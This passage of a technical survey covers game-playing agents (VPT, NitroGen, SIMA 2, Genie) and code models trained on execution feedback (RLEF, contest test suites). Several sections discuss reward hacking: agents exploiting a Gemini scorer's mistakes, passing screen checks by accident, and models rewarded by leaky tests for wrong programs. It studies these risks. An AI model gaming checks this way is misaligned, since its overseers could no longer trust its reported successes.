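Agents built on language models have since gone further. In October 2026, four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in just over 27 hours, according to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026). They controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs and did not use the screen or keyboard, so they avoided the problem VPT set out to solve. Agents still don't find diamonds routinely. In *EviCraft* (2026), when agents could use only knowledge grounded in what they had perceived, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a diamond in 72% of runs and smaller models in 32% to 40%.

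### Recorded play beyond Minecraft

Later projects extended inverse dynamics to other software. *Pixels to Play* (2025) labels public gameplay video to train a model for 3D games, and *Watch and Learn* (2025) infers clicks, scrolling and typed text from consecutive screenshots. *D2E* (2025) trained one labeller on many games so that it could handle games it had never seen, but its keyboard accuracy on such games varies widely. Pillai and colleagues cite 63% for Battlefield 6 and 28% for Ogu and the Secret Forest.

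NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the guesswork by reading players' inputs from an overlay in the video. Speedrunners began showing a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it, and some other players now do the same. The team collected 71,000 hours of such footage. They trained a network to read the controller using eight million artificial examples, made by pasting controller images with known button states onto game frames. In tests against logged input, the network read buttons with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. This method can recover a press that has no visible effect in the game, though the overlays lag slightly and players may assign the same button to different functions.

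After filtering, 40,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,000 games remained. The researchers blacked out the picture of the controller, because the policy could otherwise have read the correct actions from it, and trained a model with 500 million parameters by behaviour cloning alone. To measure transfer, they left one game out of this training, fine-tuned the model on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained on the game from scratch. With 30 hours of data from a 3D role-playing game, the pretrained model's success rate was higher in relative terms by 52% on combat, 25% on navigation and 5% on tasks specific to that game. The model evidently learned habits that many action games share. The test environment froze the game while the model computed its next actions, so the results do not show that it can play in real time.

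General Intuition has access to far more footage. Its sister company Medal runs an app for saving game clips, and its more than 17 million monthly players save clips at a pace of 3 billion a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). Medal describes combining clips with records of the player's actions and game events, which would make inverse dynamics unnecessary wherever the records are complete. Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, reports that General Intuition turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for this data.

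General Intuition has announced a single model, drawing on the play of millions of people, that is meant to act in games, simulations and robots. According to Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, the company was starting to make models available by September 2026. Its published research with the laboratory Kyutai and the game company Epic Games is instead about a world model, which generates the next state of an environment in response to actions. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained this model on the car-football game Rocket League. It produces four-player matches at 20 frames a second and usually stays stable for minutes or longer. The training data, which the researchers have released, was 10,000 hours of matches between bots with every controller input logged.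 The paper shows that recorded actions can teach a model how a game responds, but it does not test whether Medal's clips can teach a model to play.

### What a recording leaves out

If a policy turns left where the recorded player turned right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened, and errors can compound. VPT solved this by running the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the game with a world model, so their agent, Dreamer 4, never played Minecraft itself during training. They used 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings to train the world model, a first policy and a reward model that predicts when a task has succeeded. The policy then practised inside the world model, starting from recorded moments, while the reward model scored its attempts.

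In hour-long tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the same recordings by imitation made the pickaxe in 11%. VPT did far better than either after reinforcement learning, but it had practised in the actual game. Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT trained by imitation alone, which rarely got beyond sticks. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all the video OpenAI found. The 70,000 hours OpenAI kept are about 28 times what Dreamer 4 used.

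Their comparison also casts some doubt on one of VPT's main conclusions, that contractor recordings are more useful for training a labeller than for direct imitation. A newer policy cloned directly from relevant parts of the contractor data outperformed VPT's cloned policy. The two policies differ in method as well as data, so the comparison is not conclusive. World models may also reduce the need for action labels. With actions supplied for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, Dreamer 4's world model achieved 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another.

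The value of practice in a world model depends on how accurately the model responds to actions. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft, but the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

The logs also don't record players' intent. OpenAI's contractors did nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they were waiting for a furnace, thinking or fetching a glass of water, all of which look the same in the log. Early cloned policies were often idle 95% of the time, so the team removed idle frames from the training data. Magne and colleagues had the same problem and discarded any stretch of video in which the player was inactive for more than half the time. Both filters also remove some moments when waiting was the right choice.

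Most recordings come without an instruction. VPT's main policy does what Minecraft players typically do, or what earns it item rewards, and it can't be told to do anything else. NitroGen takes no language input either. Baker and colleagues tried using players' commentary in place of instructions, since people often say what they are about to do. They fine-tuned a smaller policy on about 17,000 hours of captioned video, pairing each 30-second stretch with the words spoken around it. The policy travelled farther when given the sentence "I'm going to explore" and collected more seeds when given a prompt about them. The researchers call this weak steerability. Commentary strays off the subject and may describe something the player did a minute ago, whereas the recordings used to train Google DeepMind's SIMA agents pair play with instructions.

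## SIMA 2: practice in commercial 3D games and generated worlds

SIMA, the Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, carries out written instructions in 3D games. With the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to build an agent that could do what a person asked in many different games, regardless of score. SIMA 1 learned more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening the map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, *SIMA 2* (2025). The technical report, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), describes training the new agent in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3.

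VPT's reward was based on Minecraft's record of every item a player obtains. Most commercial games don't give outside software this kind of record, so the SIMA 2 team needed other ways to tell whether the agent had followed an instruction.

### Video in, text out

SIMA 2 receives the game as 720p video frames and has no access to the game's internal data. From time to time, the harness adds the latest frame to the model's history, which also holds the user's instructions and the model's earlier reasoning and replies. The model then writes text in a fixed format, which a program turns into a short sequence of mouse movements, mouse clicks and key presses, using 96 keys of a standard keyboard. The text can also contain private reasoning or a message to the user.

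Because the actions are text, an ordinary language model can serve as the policy. SIMA 2 uses Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family, because the game keeps running while the model generates its next action. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its annotated recordings, and it could not generate text. SIMA 2 can find "the house colored like a ripe tomato" and follow instructions in French or emojis, although the instructions in its recordings are all in English.

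Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to play the games well. Without training on gameplay, and despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%.

The need for speed also limits the model's memory to a short stretch of play. For longer tasks, the team had Gemini Pro periodically review the recent video, give SIMA 2 its next instruction and write a summary for its own next review. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

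### Attaching instructions to play

Recordings of people make up most of the gameplay data, though the SIMA Team doesn't say how many hours it collected. In the simplest arrangement, one person plays freely and later describes what they did at particular frames of the recording. This captures varied, natural play, but the descriptions may not match what the player was trying to do at the time. A player who set out for iron, got lost and found copper by chance might write "mine copper", which would pair that instruction with several minutes of wandering.

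In "Setter-Solver" play, which SIMA 1 also used, one person (the Setter) watches the screen and gives instructions, and another (the Solver) controls the character. The Setter can affect the game only through the Solver, so each instruction comes before the actions it causes. VPT's commentary lacked this causal link to the actions. The drawback is that each hour of play requires two people.

The team also had players start from a prepared point and follow specific instructions, such as "Craft a stone axe". These episodes ended when time ran out or the player decided the task was done. Other people then watched recordings and judged whether the player had succeeded, or which of two players had done better.

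Software cut most of the recordings into shorter spans, each with one instruction and the matching frames and actions. The model learned from these spans by behaviour cloning, with ordinary Gemini training data mixed in to preserve its other abilities.

These recordings don't include the players' reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for a relatively small number of good clips, each showing a player completing one instruction. The added text had to fit both what the player could see and what the player did. The team calls the result bridge data because it connects language to action. Gemini Pro reconstructed the reasoning afterward, so it may have given a clear reason for something the player did on a hunch.

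Some bridge clips continue after the task is finished and show the player doing nothing, which teaches the agent to stop. OpenAI's team removed such idle frames from VPT's data, but some of them are useful when the agent is following an instruction, because it then has a reason to stand still once it has finished.

### Tasks from saved games

After supervised training, SIMA 2 continued training with reinforcement learning. Each task has three parts, $(s_0, g, f)$, where $s_0$ is a saved game, $g$ is an instruction and $f$ is a function that checks whether the attempt succeeded. The agent loads the saved game, attempts the instruction and earns a reward if the attempt passes the check. Some tasks add smaller rewards for following instructions closely. Others consist of a screenshot, a question about it and a human-provided answer.

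People wrote most of the tasks. Contractors started from random saved games, explored the surroundings and suggested several things a player could do. The team found more tasks by running the checking functions over all its human recordings. For example, if the function for gathering wood returns success at some point in a recording, a saved game from near that point can become the start of a new "gather wood" task.

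The team kept only tasks that a person could complete within the time limit. It left ASKA and Minecraft out of this stage so that it could test the agent on unfamiliar games. The report does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or give the number of tasks.

### Checking a game from the outside

The research environments let software read the true state of the world directly. For the task "lift the cube", a program can compare the cube's height before and after the attempt. This is the most reliable of the team's checks, but it covers only the conditions that a programmer thought to write down. If the agent knocked the cube onto a shelf by accident, a check on height alone would count this as a success.

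In commercial games, the team's software checks the agent's attempts by reading the screen. Games often announce events in pop-ups and menus, which text recognition can detect. Other functions check the colour of certain pixels or the keys the agent pressed. Someone has to write each function by hand, but it can then check any number of attempts. These functions cannot detect events that the game does not announce. For example, walking up to a particular tree may produce no text.

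Checking for on-screen text can also pass an agent that succeeds by accident. In the SIMA 1 evaluations, a task counted as complete as soon as the expected text appeared, so an agent that flicked through every menu would pass "open the inventory" without stopping there. For SIMA 2, the team required the text to stay on screen for several seconds where that made sense, so the agent had to pause once it had finished. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after succeeding. These rules make accidental passes rarer, but an agent that reaches the right screen by chance and then pauses would still pass.

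The team also added sequences of tasks in which the agent gets each instruction after completing the previous one and must complete them all. An agent that succeeds at 80% of single tasks would complete four in a row only 41% of the time.

For tasks that no program can check, people rate a video of the attempt. Raters disagree, so the team collects five independent ratings per video. If each rater were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. More raters don't help when the video is unclear, because raters tend to make the same mistake. Human ratings also cost far more than the other checks, which makes them better suited to tests than to training.

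### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in its training environments, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Every test began from a saved game that was not in the training data. SIMA 1 scored lower than in its original evaluation because the new tests are harder.

An agent could score higher than the human players did. The players had experience with the games, but some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people lost time to inattention, technical delays and awkward controls. They did better without the time limits. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance in interacting with the environment and handling objects, and lagged in gathering resources and in combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires creeping up from downwind and striking quickly, and the deer is difficult to chase if it bolts.

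Learning to play weakened some of the model's other abilities. The table shows how its scores changed relative to the original Gemini model.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team describes these losses as minor. That is fair for programming, but a 19.5% drop would lower a science score of 60 to about 48. The losses would probably have been worse without the ordinary Gemini data in the mixture, since other researchers have found that training on actions alone can eliminate a model's ability to converse.

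ASKA and Minecraft served as tests of whether SIMA 2's skills carry over to new games. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, went on sale only in June 2024, so Gemini had less web material about it to learn from than about Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both games. SIMA 1 could do only 2 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 succeeded in at least some attempts at 26.

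For comparison, the team recruited people who knew video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The team considers SIMA 2 close to this level but warns against reading much into the comparison. People learned the games within two or three tasks. They tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored badly.

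In a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person told it what to do at each stage. It worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to keep the mouse button pressed to use a suction tool. In comments collected by NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called the work an interesting result. He said earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded, and called playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode".

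### Gemini as task-setter and scorer

People have to make recordings and write checks for every new game, so the team tried to have SIMA 2 learn ASKA from its own attempts, with two other Gemini models in place of the people.

The first of these, the task-setter, views the running game and proposes a task the agent could probably complete from its current position. After the agent makes an attempt, the second, a reward model, scores a video of it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of paired videos. The scored attempts go into a growing dataset, the agent trains on them, and the improved agent starts the next round.

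The report doesn't explain how the scores affect the training. The agent might imitate only its successful attempts, as in filtered fine-tuning, or it might also learn from its failures. The report also doesn't give the number of rounds, referring only to "successive iterations".

The team first tested the loop without the task-setter, on a fixed set of tasks supplied by people. These included gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. By the end, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. It had also learned to recognise previously unfamiliar objects, such as the rain collector.

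In the second experiment, the task-setter chose what to practise. The team told it to concentrate on skills that help a player advance in ASKA and gave it the agent's recent results, so that it could return to skills the agent was weak at. One of these was using the crafting menu, which works quite differently from the menus in the training games. The agent eventually learned to use it.

To test the result, people guided each agent through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to advance. The agent that had practised got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

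### How far to trust the scores

On the fixed tasks, the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent's score would also rise if it learned to exploit the model's consistent mistakes. The team already had screen-reading checks for ASKA, which it used to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1, but it reports progress on the fixed tasks only as reward model scores.

The comparison with people is also less impressive than it looks, because people lose points if they wander a little while completing a task. The agent could therefore exceed the human average by taking fewer unnecessary steps, without completing more tasks.

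Mistakes by the scorer do the most damage while the agent is still bad at a task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeed, $a$ the share of successes that the scorer accepts and $b$ the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose the scorer is right nine times out of ten, so that $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. If the agent succeeds half the time, 90% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If it succeeds only one time in ten, just 50% are, and the other half would train the agent on failed attempts in the next round. The agent succeeds least often in new games, where it has the most to learn.

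The SIMA Team gives no error rate for this scorer, though researchers have measured error rates for model judges of web agents. The rubric matched human preferences on a small set of videos, but attempts by a later version of the agent may look different from those. The agent, the task-setter and the scorer are all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. If they all mistook a water barrel for a rain collector, the agent could walk to the barrel every time and get full marks.

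The technology tree is better evidence because the game's rules determine whether a player has built a shelter. The agent had to combine several skills to get that far, and inflated scores could not have helped it. People still chose each instruction, so the test shows that the agent could carry out the steps but not that it could plan them.

### Training in generated worlds

Gemini can set and score the tasks, but the agent still needs games to play. Google DeepMind (2024) described the shortage of rich and varied environments as a traditional bottleneck in training agents of this kind when it announced Genie 2, a model that generates playable 3D worlds. Genie 2's successor, Genie 3, creates a world from a description or an image and updates the picture as the user presses keys. It runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, according to the NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3*, so SIMA 2 can use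 it like any other game.

The SIMA Team ran the same cycle of attempts, scores and retraining in Genie 3. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team also tested it on tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks, which the agent had not practised.

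The team calls this a preliminary example. The tasks mostly involved navigating to something, and Gemini gave all the scores. The improvement in natural landscapes shows that the agent did more than memorise the city scenes, but it doesn't rule out scoring errors, because Gemini could wrongly reward the same behaviour in both settings. Generated worlds also have no technology tree that could be used to check the agent's progress independently.

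According to The Decoder, Genie 3 responds only to the agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goal. This is a useful safeguard, since it keeps the simulation from producing the mushroom just because the agent is looking for one.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie on October 27, 2026, with sound, more realistic physics and more natural human movement. Its use for training agents is still mainly a prospect. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, lists among future applications worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, and it reports no new training results.

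The limitations on that page matter for training. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, whereas the shelter in ASKA took up to an hour. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that scenes can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Objects may still change or disappear as the agent moves around, which could make a good attempt fail. Readable text often appears only if the user's description included it, so software that checks success by reading the screen would have little text to check, and a model or a person would have to judge the attempts instead.

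Genie 4 may also weaken the safeguard in Genie 3. Gangwar explains that for complicated events, a Gemini model breaks the user's prompt into steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. In an early robotics experiment, Google DeepMind had Gemini 4 Argon write a plan for a task and fed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while it generated the scene. This is a convenient way to show a robot completing a task, but in training, a simulator that receives the plan might show a success that the agent's actions would not have caused.

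*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work with game studios. SIMA 2 was still the current version when the article appeared in August 2026. The newest partnership involves EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003 and run its economy themselves. Google DeepMind plans to start in an offline copy of the game and study memory, continual learning and planning over weeks or months. This would test SIMA 2's short memory far more severely than an hour in ASKA.

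## RLEF: training on the results of running code

SIMA 2's developers needed screen readers, human raters and a second model to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Code is easier to check because a computer can run it against tests. A failed run also produces text, such as an error message or a wrong output, which a language model can read before it tries again.

As of 2024, models made poor use of that text. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fixed their own programs. The gains were often modest and sometimes absent once the computation used for repairs was counted. Repairs worked better when a stronger model wrote the feedback, which suggests that the models had trouble working out what was wrong. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta, 2024) found the same problem on contest questions.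 GPT-4o solved 25.3% of them with three independent attempts and 24.3% when it received test results between attempts. Meta's Llama 3.1 models often returned the same program even after being shown the error.

Researchers used test results as rewards before RLEF (reinforcement learning with execution feedback). CodeRL (2022) trained a second network to predict whether a program would pass, fail or crash, and a separate model to repair failures. PPOCoder (2023) trained code models with PPO, and RLTF (2023) gave more finely graded rewards for different test results. RLEF also adds the output of each run to the conversation as text and trains the model on what it writes next.

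### One problem, up to three attempts

The training problems come from CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 programming-contest problems that DeepMind assembled for its AlphaCode system. Each problem has a few public tests, usually the examples in its description, and a larger set of private ones.

One problem in the paper is to find the largest possible remainder when $a$ is divided by $b$, where $l \le b \le a \le r$ for two given integers $l$ and $r$. The trained model's first program printed 13 instead of 12 for the range 8 to 26. The harness ran the program on the public test and returned the input, the expected output and the actual output, followed by a request to try again. The second program tried every possible $b$. One range in the test contains almost a billion numbers, so the program ran too long and the harness returned a timeout message. The third program calculated the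 answer directly and passed.

An episode ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has used its three attempts. The harness then runs the final program on all the tests, public and private, to set the reward. The model never receives the private tests' inputs or outputs, so it can't copy the expected answers into its next program. A small public set also saves time, because the harness runs the full suite only once per episode. However, a program can pass the public tests, end the episode and then fail a private test, with no chance of repair. The evaluation problems have a median of one public test.

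### The reward and who gets credit

Each response earns a task reward $r_t$ minus a KL penalty like the one in the InstructGPT recipe, $R_t = r_t - \beta k_t$, where $k_t$ is the log-ratio between the response's probability under the policy and under the starting model. The task reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for a final program that passes every test} \\ -1 & \text{for a final program that fails at least one} \\ -0.2 & \text{for a response without valid code} \end{cases}$$

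Any other response has a task reward of 0. Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 after early experiments in which the model wrote invalid code in its non-final responses. Here is an episode in which the model recovers from such a response:

| Attempt | Result | Task reward | Total from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid code | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong answer on a public test | 0 | 1 |
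| 3 | Passes all tests | +1 | 1 |

The task reward for the whole episode is 0.8. If the third program had failed, it would have been −1.2. The reward is not discounted for delay, so an episode with two valid but wrong programs followed by a correct one gets the same reward as an episode where the first program is correct.

Training uses an unusual version of PPO in which the policy chooses one token at a time, but the value function makes only one prediction per response, at the last token of the preceding prompt. Every token in the response therefore gets the same advantage. When Gehring and colleagues had the value function make a prediction at every token, the 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate on the test problems was 13.7% instead of 16.0%.

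RLEF also averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens when computing the KL penalty, instead of adding them up. Suppose training has made each of 200 tokens 10% more likely. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, the sum would give a penalty of $0.05 \times 200 \times \ln 1.1 \approx 0.95$, almost cancelling the reward for a correct solution. The average gives about 0.005. Using the sum would also have favoured short responses.

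A training run took about 20 hours, using 288 H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,304 for the 70-billion-parameter model. More than half of the GPUs generated attempts while the rest updated the weights. The smaller model trained on about three million episodes, at 1,024 episodes for every four updates.

### Results on contest problems

The table shows the share of the 165 test problems that each model solved with a budget of three programs. It compares three independent programs with one episode of up to three attempts with feedback.

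| Training | 8B, independent | 8B, with feedback | 70B, independent | 70B, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 3.1 Instruct | 11.6% | 10.5% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | – | 10.0% | – | 27.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 9.9% | 10.9% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| RLEF | 9.5% | 16.0% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

The larger model's gain from 27.5% to 40.1% amounts to about 21 more problems. The first and revised versions of the paper have the same main results, although one sentence in each gives 38.0% where the tables have 40.1%. When Gehring and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2025, their abstract referred to "large performance gains" and no longer called the results state of the art. In their summary of *RLEF* for the conference, they acknowledge that separate work on reasoning had by then brought significant gains in coding too.

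For the filtered fine-tuning, the team had the untrained 70B model make 100 attempts at each training problem, kept the 313,639 successful episodes and trained on the final program in each. This did not help on the test problems. The fine-tuning used only successes from a fixed model, whereas RLEF also learned from failures and kept collecting new episodes as the model improved. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

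Training on single answers improved the larger model even when it was later allowed feedback, but RLEF added another seven points. The team also tried a CodeRL-style system, in which the 8B model trained on single answers wrote the first program and a separate repair model wrote up to two more. This system solved 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for RLEF.

AlphaCodium, a system of prompts built around GPT-4, had reached 29% by submitting five programs chosen from 100. With a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, the 70B model solved 50.3% of problems before RLEF training and 54.5% after it. The original model could therefore achieve most of what the trained model did with three attempts, if it was allowed many more. *DeepSeekMath* reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in mathematics.

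### Does the model use the feedback?

A model could improve over three attempts without reading the error messages, by writing three different programs. To test this, the team gave the trained models feedback from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer errors, and the harm from the false feedback grew as the team allowed more attempts. But false feedback had less effect on whether any of ten solutions was right. The models apparently resorted to trying different programs, so variety probably explains part of the gain.

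Removing the feedback during training gives clearer evidence. An 8B model that always wrote three programs in training, without seeing test output between them, scored 10.9%, the same as a model trained on single answers.

The skill carried over to two sets of easier programming questions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the feedback has a different format. With feedback, the 70B model rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+. The 8B model gained 5.6 and 2.6 points, respectively. These gains are modest, and the 8B model got slightly worse at MBPP+ without feedback. For the same total number of programs, episodes of five attempts did best, and episodes of ten brought no further benefit.

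### How accurate are contest tests?

The first program in the remainder problem was wrong only when $r$ was even and $l$ was at most about half of $r$. Just one of the four cases in the public test met that condition. Without that case, the program would have passed and gone on to the private tests, which might have missed the error too.

Contest websites don't publish their private tests, so CodeContests includes many tests made by altering existing inputs. An altered input can break a problem's rules. If a problem promises that certain tasks can be put in order, for example, an altered input may make them depend on one another in a circle, leaving no right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, had a language model write a program for each problem to check whether inputs follow the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were valid.

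The team then ran 1.72 million programs by contestants, each already known to be correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Some of these problems have several valid answers, but the tests accept only the stored one. In RLEF, such a problem gives almost every attempt a reward of −1. The value function can learn to predict this, so the problem mostly wastes computing time. A test that passes incorrect programs does more harm, because training then makes the model more likely to write them.

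In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on about 11 million programs. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each suite and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. The model scored 25.1% before this training.

| Test suite | Right programs passed | Wrong programs rejected | LiveCodeBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
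| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 83.8% | 89.4% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The 85.2% in the first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. If the tests for 4,000 of the 10,166 problems rejected nine in ten correct programs, the average acceptance rate per problem could not be above 65%. Cai and colleagues first discarded supposedly correct programs that failed the public tests, and they used a checker that accepts alternative answers. These two steps probably explain much of the gap. The original dataset has no such checker, so in ordinary use its tests probably reject more correct programs than the table suggests.

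Even the more favourable figures imply a lot of false rewards. If a model's programs are right one time in ten, and the error rates for contestants' programs apply to them, only

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.852}{0.1 \times 0.852 + 0.9 \times 0.185} \approx 34\%$$

of the programs that pass CodeContests would be right. With CodeContests-O the share would be 52%. The true shares may be higher, because a weak model's mistakes are probably cruder than a contestant's and easier to catch.

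To build CodeContests-O, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 write a program that generates tests for each problem. They ran the tests on solutions known to be correct or incorrect, showed GPT-5 which ones the tests had misjudged, and had it revise the generator up to three times. The training results suggest that wrongly rejecting correct programs also matters. HardTests and CodeContests+ catch incorrect programs about equally often, but HardTests rejects far more correct ones, and the model trained on it did worse, though the two suites may differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that better tests helped less when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model, adding 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

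Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, isolated the effect of weak tests in a preregistered experiment. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained with GRPO on the same 250 simple Python tasks. One was rewarded by the original tests, about three per task, and the other by a separate set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the first model's reward by 8.4 points, and an audit confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests. After 400 steps, however, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.2 points ahead on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, which suggests the model was not learning to exploit gaps in the tests. The experiment used small models, short programs and short training runs, so it doesn't show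 that larger models can train safely on weak tests.

Other researchers look for tests that expose specific mistakes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that studies a wrong program that passes the existing tests, then writes an input to make it fail. The input counts only if it follows the problem's rules and a trusted solution handles it correctly. Experts checked 600 of these inputs and found all were valid. *AetherCode* (2025) combined automatic generation with expert review, and its tests correctly classified every program in its collection. That is the best result so far, but it applies only to the programs collected, and expert review is expensive for a training set of 10,000 problems.

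A developer can also make the reward more tolerant of bad tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated nearly correct programs and wrote tests to catch their errors. Their reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none and otherwise a tenth of the share passed. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 therefore gets about 0.1, far less than full marks but more than a program that fails everything. Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on LiveCodeBench after this training, compared with 65.4% using CodeContests+. Most of the difference comes from the new tests, since the model reached 67.8% without the graded reward.

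### Later training with several attempts

Passing tests remains the main source of reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using execution wherever it is available and adding other signals, such as similarity to a reference solution, only as a supplement. There is less agreement on how much partial success should count. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) contrasts the conventional all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of tests passed. The share-based reward gives more feedback on hard problems, but it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases.

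*MURPHY* (2025) replaces PPO with a version of GRPO that works over several attempts. It also credits a failed program if the resulting feedback leads to a successful repair, because a failed first attempt can still be useful if it exposes an overlooked case.

Work on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, has instead put more emphasis on early attempts. Each attempt requires slow compilation and a run on real hardware. *MusaCoder* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final or best attempt encourages a model to write a weak first program and rely heavily on feedback. Its reward therefore depends mainly on the first attempt and less on later repairs. *LEAP* (2026) also warns that training over several attempts can greatly reduce the success rate of the early ones, and it cuts back on extra attempts for easy tasks. RLEF's 8B model showed a mild form of this problem.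 Its solve rate with independent programs fell from 11.6% to 9.5%, while its rate with feedback rose.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has the model check its code between attempts without running it in a sandbox. The model writes a program, predicts its output for each test input, and uses the predictions to decide whether to submit or fix the program. Early in training, the model receives the real outputs instead, because its predictions are not yet reliable. Predicting outputs could save time where running code is slow, but a model that misunderstands its program may also mispredict the output and miss the error.

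Meta trained *CWM* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter open model, on step-by-step records of Python programs running and records of agents working in isolated containers. Meta then used reinforcement learning on tasks that included multi-turn software engineering. RLEF tasks each call for one short program, and Gehring and colleagues left open how to extend the method to larger tasks that a model must break into parts, such as changes to a whole repository.

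## Software repositories turned into training tasks

RLEF's contest problems come with a description and a set of tests, and the history of public software projects contains much the same material. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a user describes a problem in an issue, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. The issue can serve as the instruction, the code before the merge as the starting point, and the project's tests as the verifier. The benchmark SWE-bench used this method in 2023 to evaluate models, and developers have since used it to produce many more tasks for training.

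### From a merged fix to a verifier
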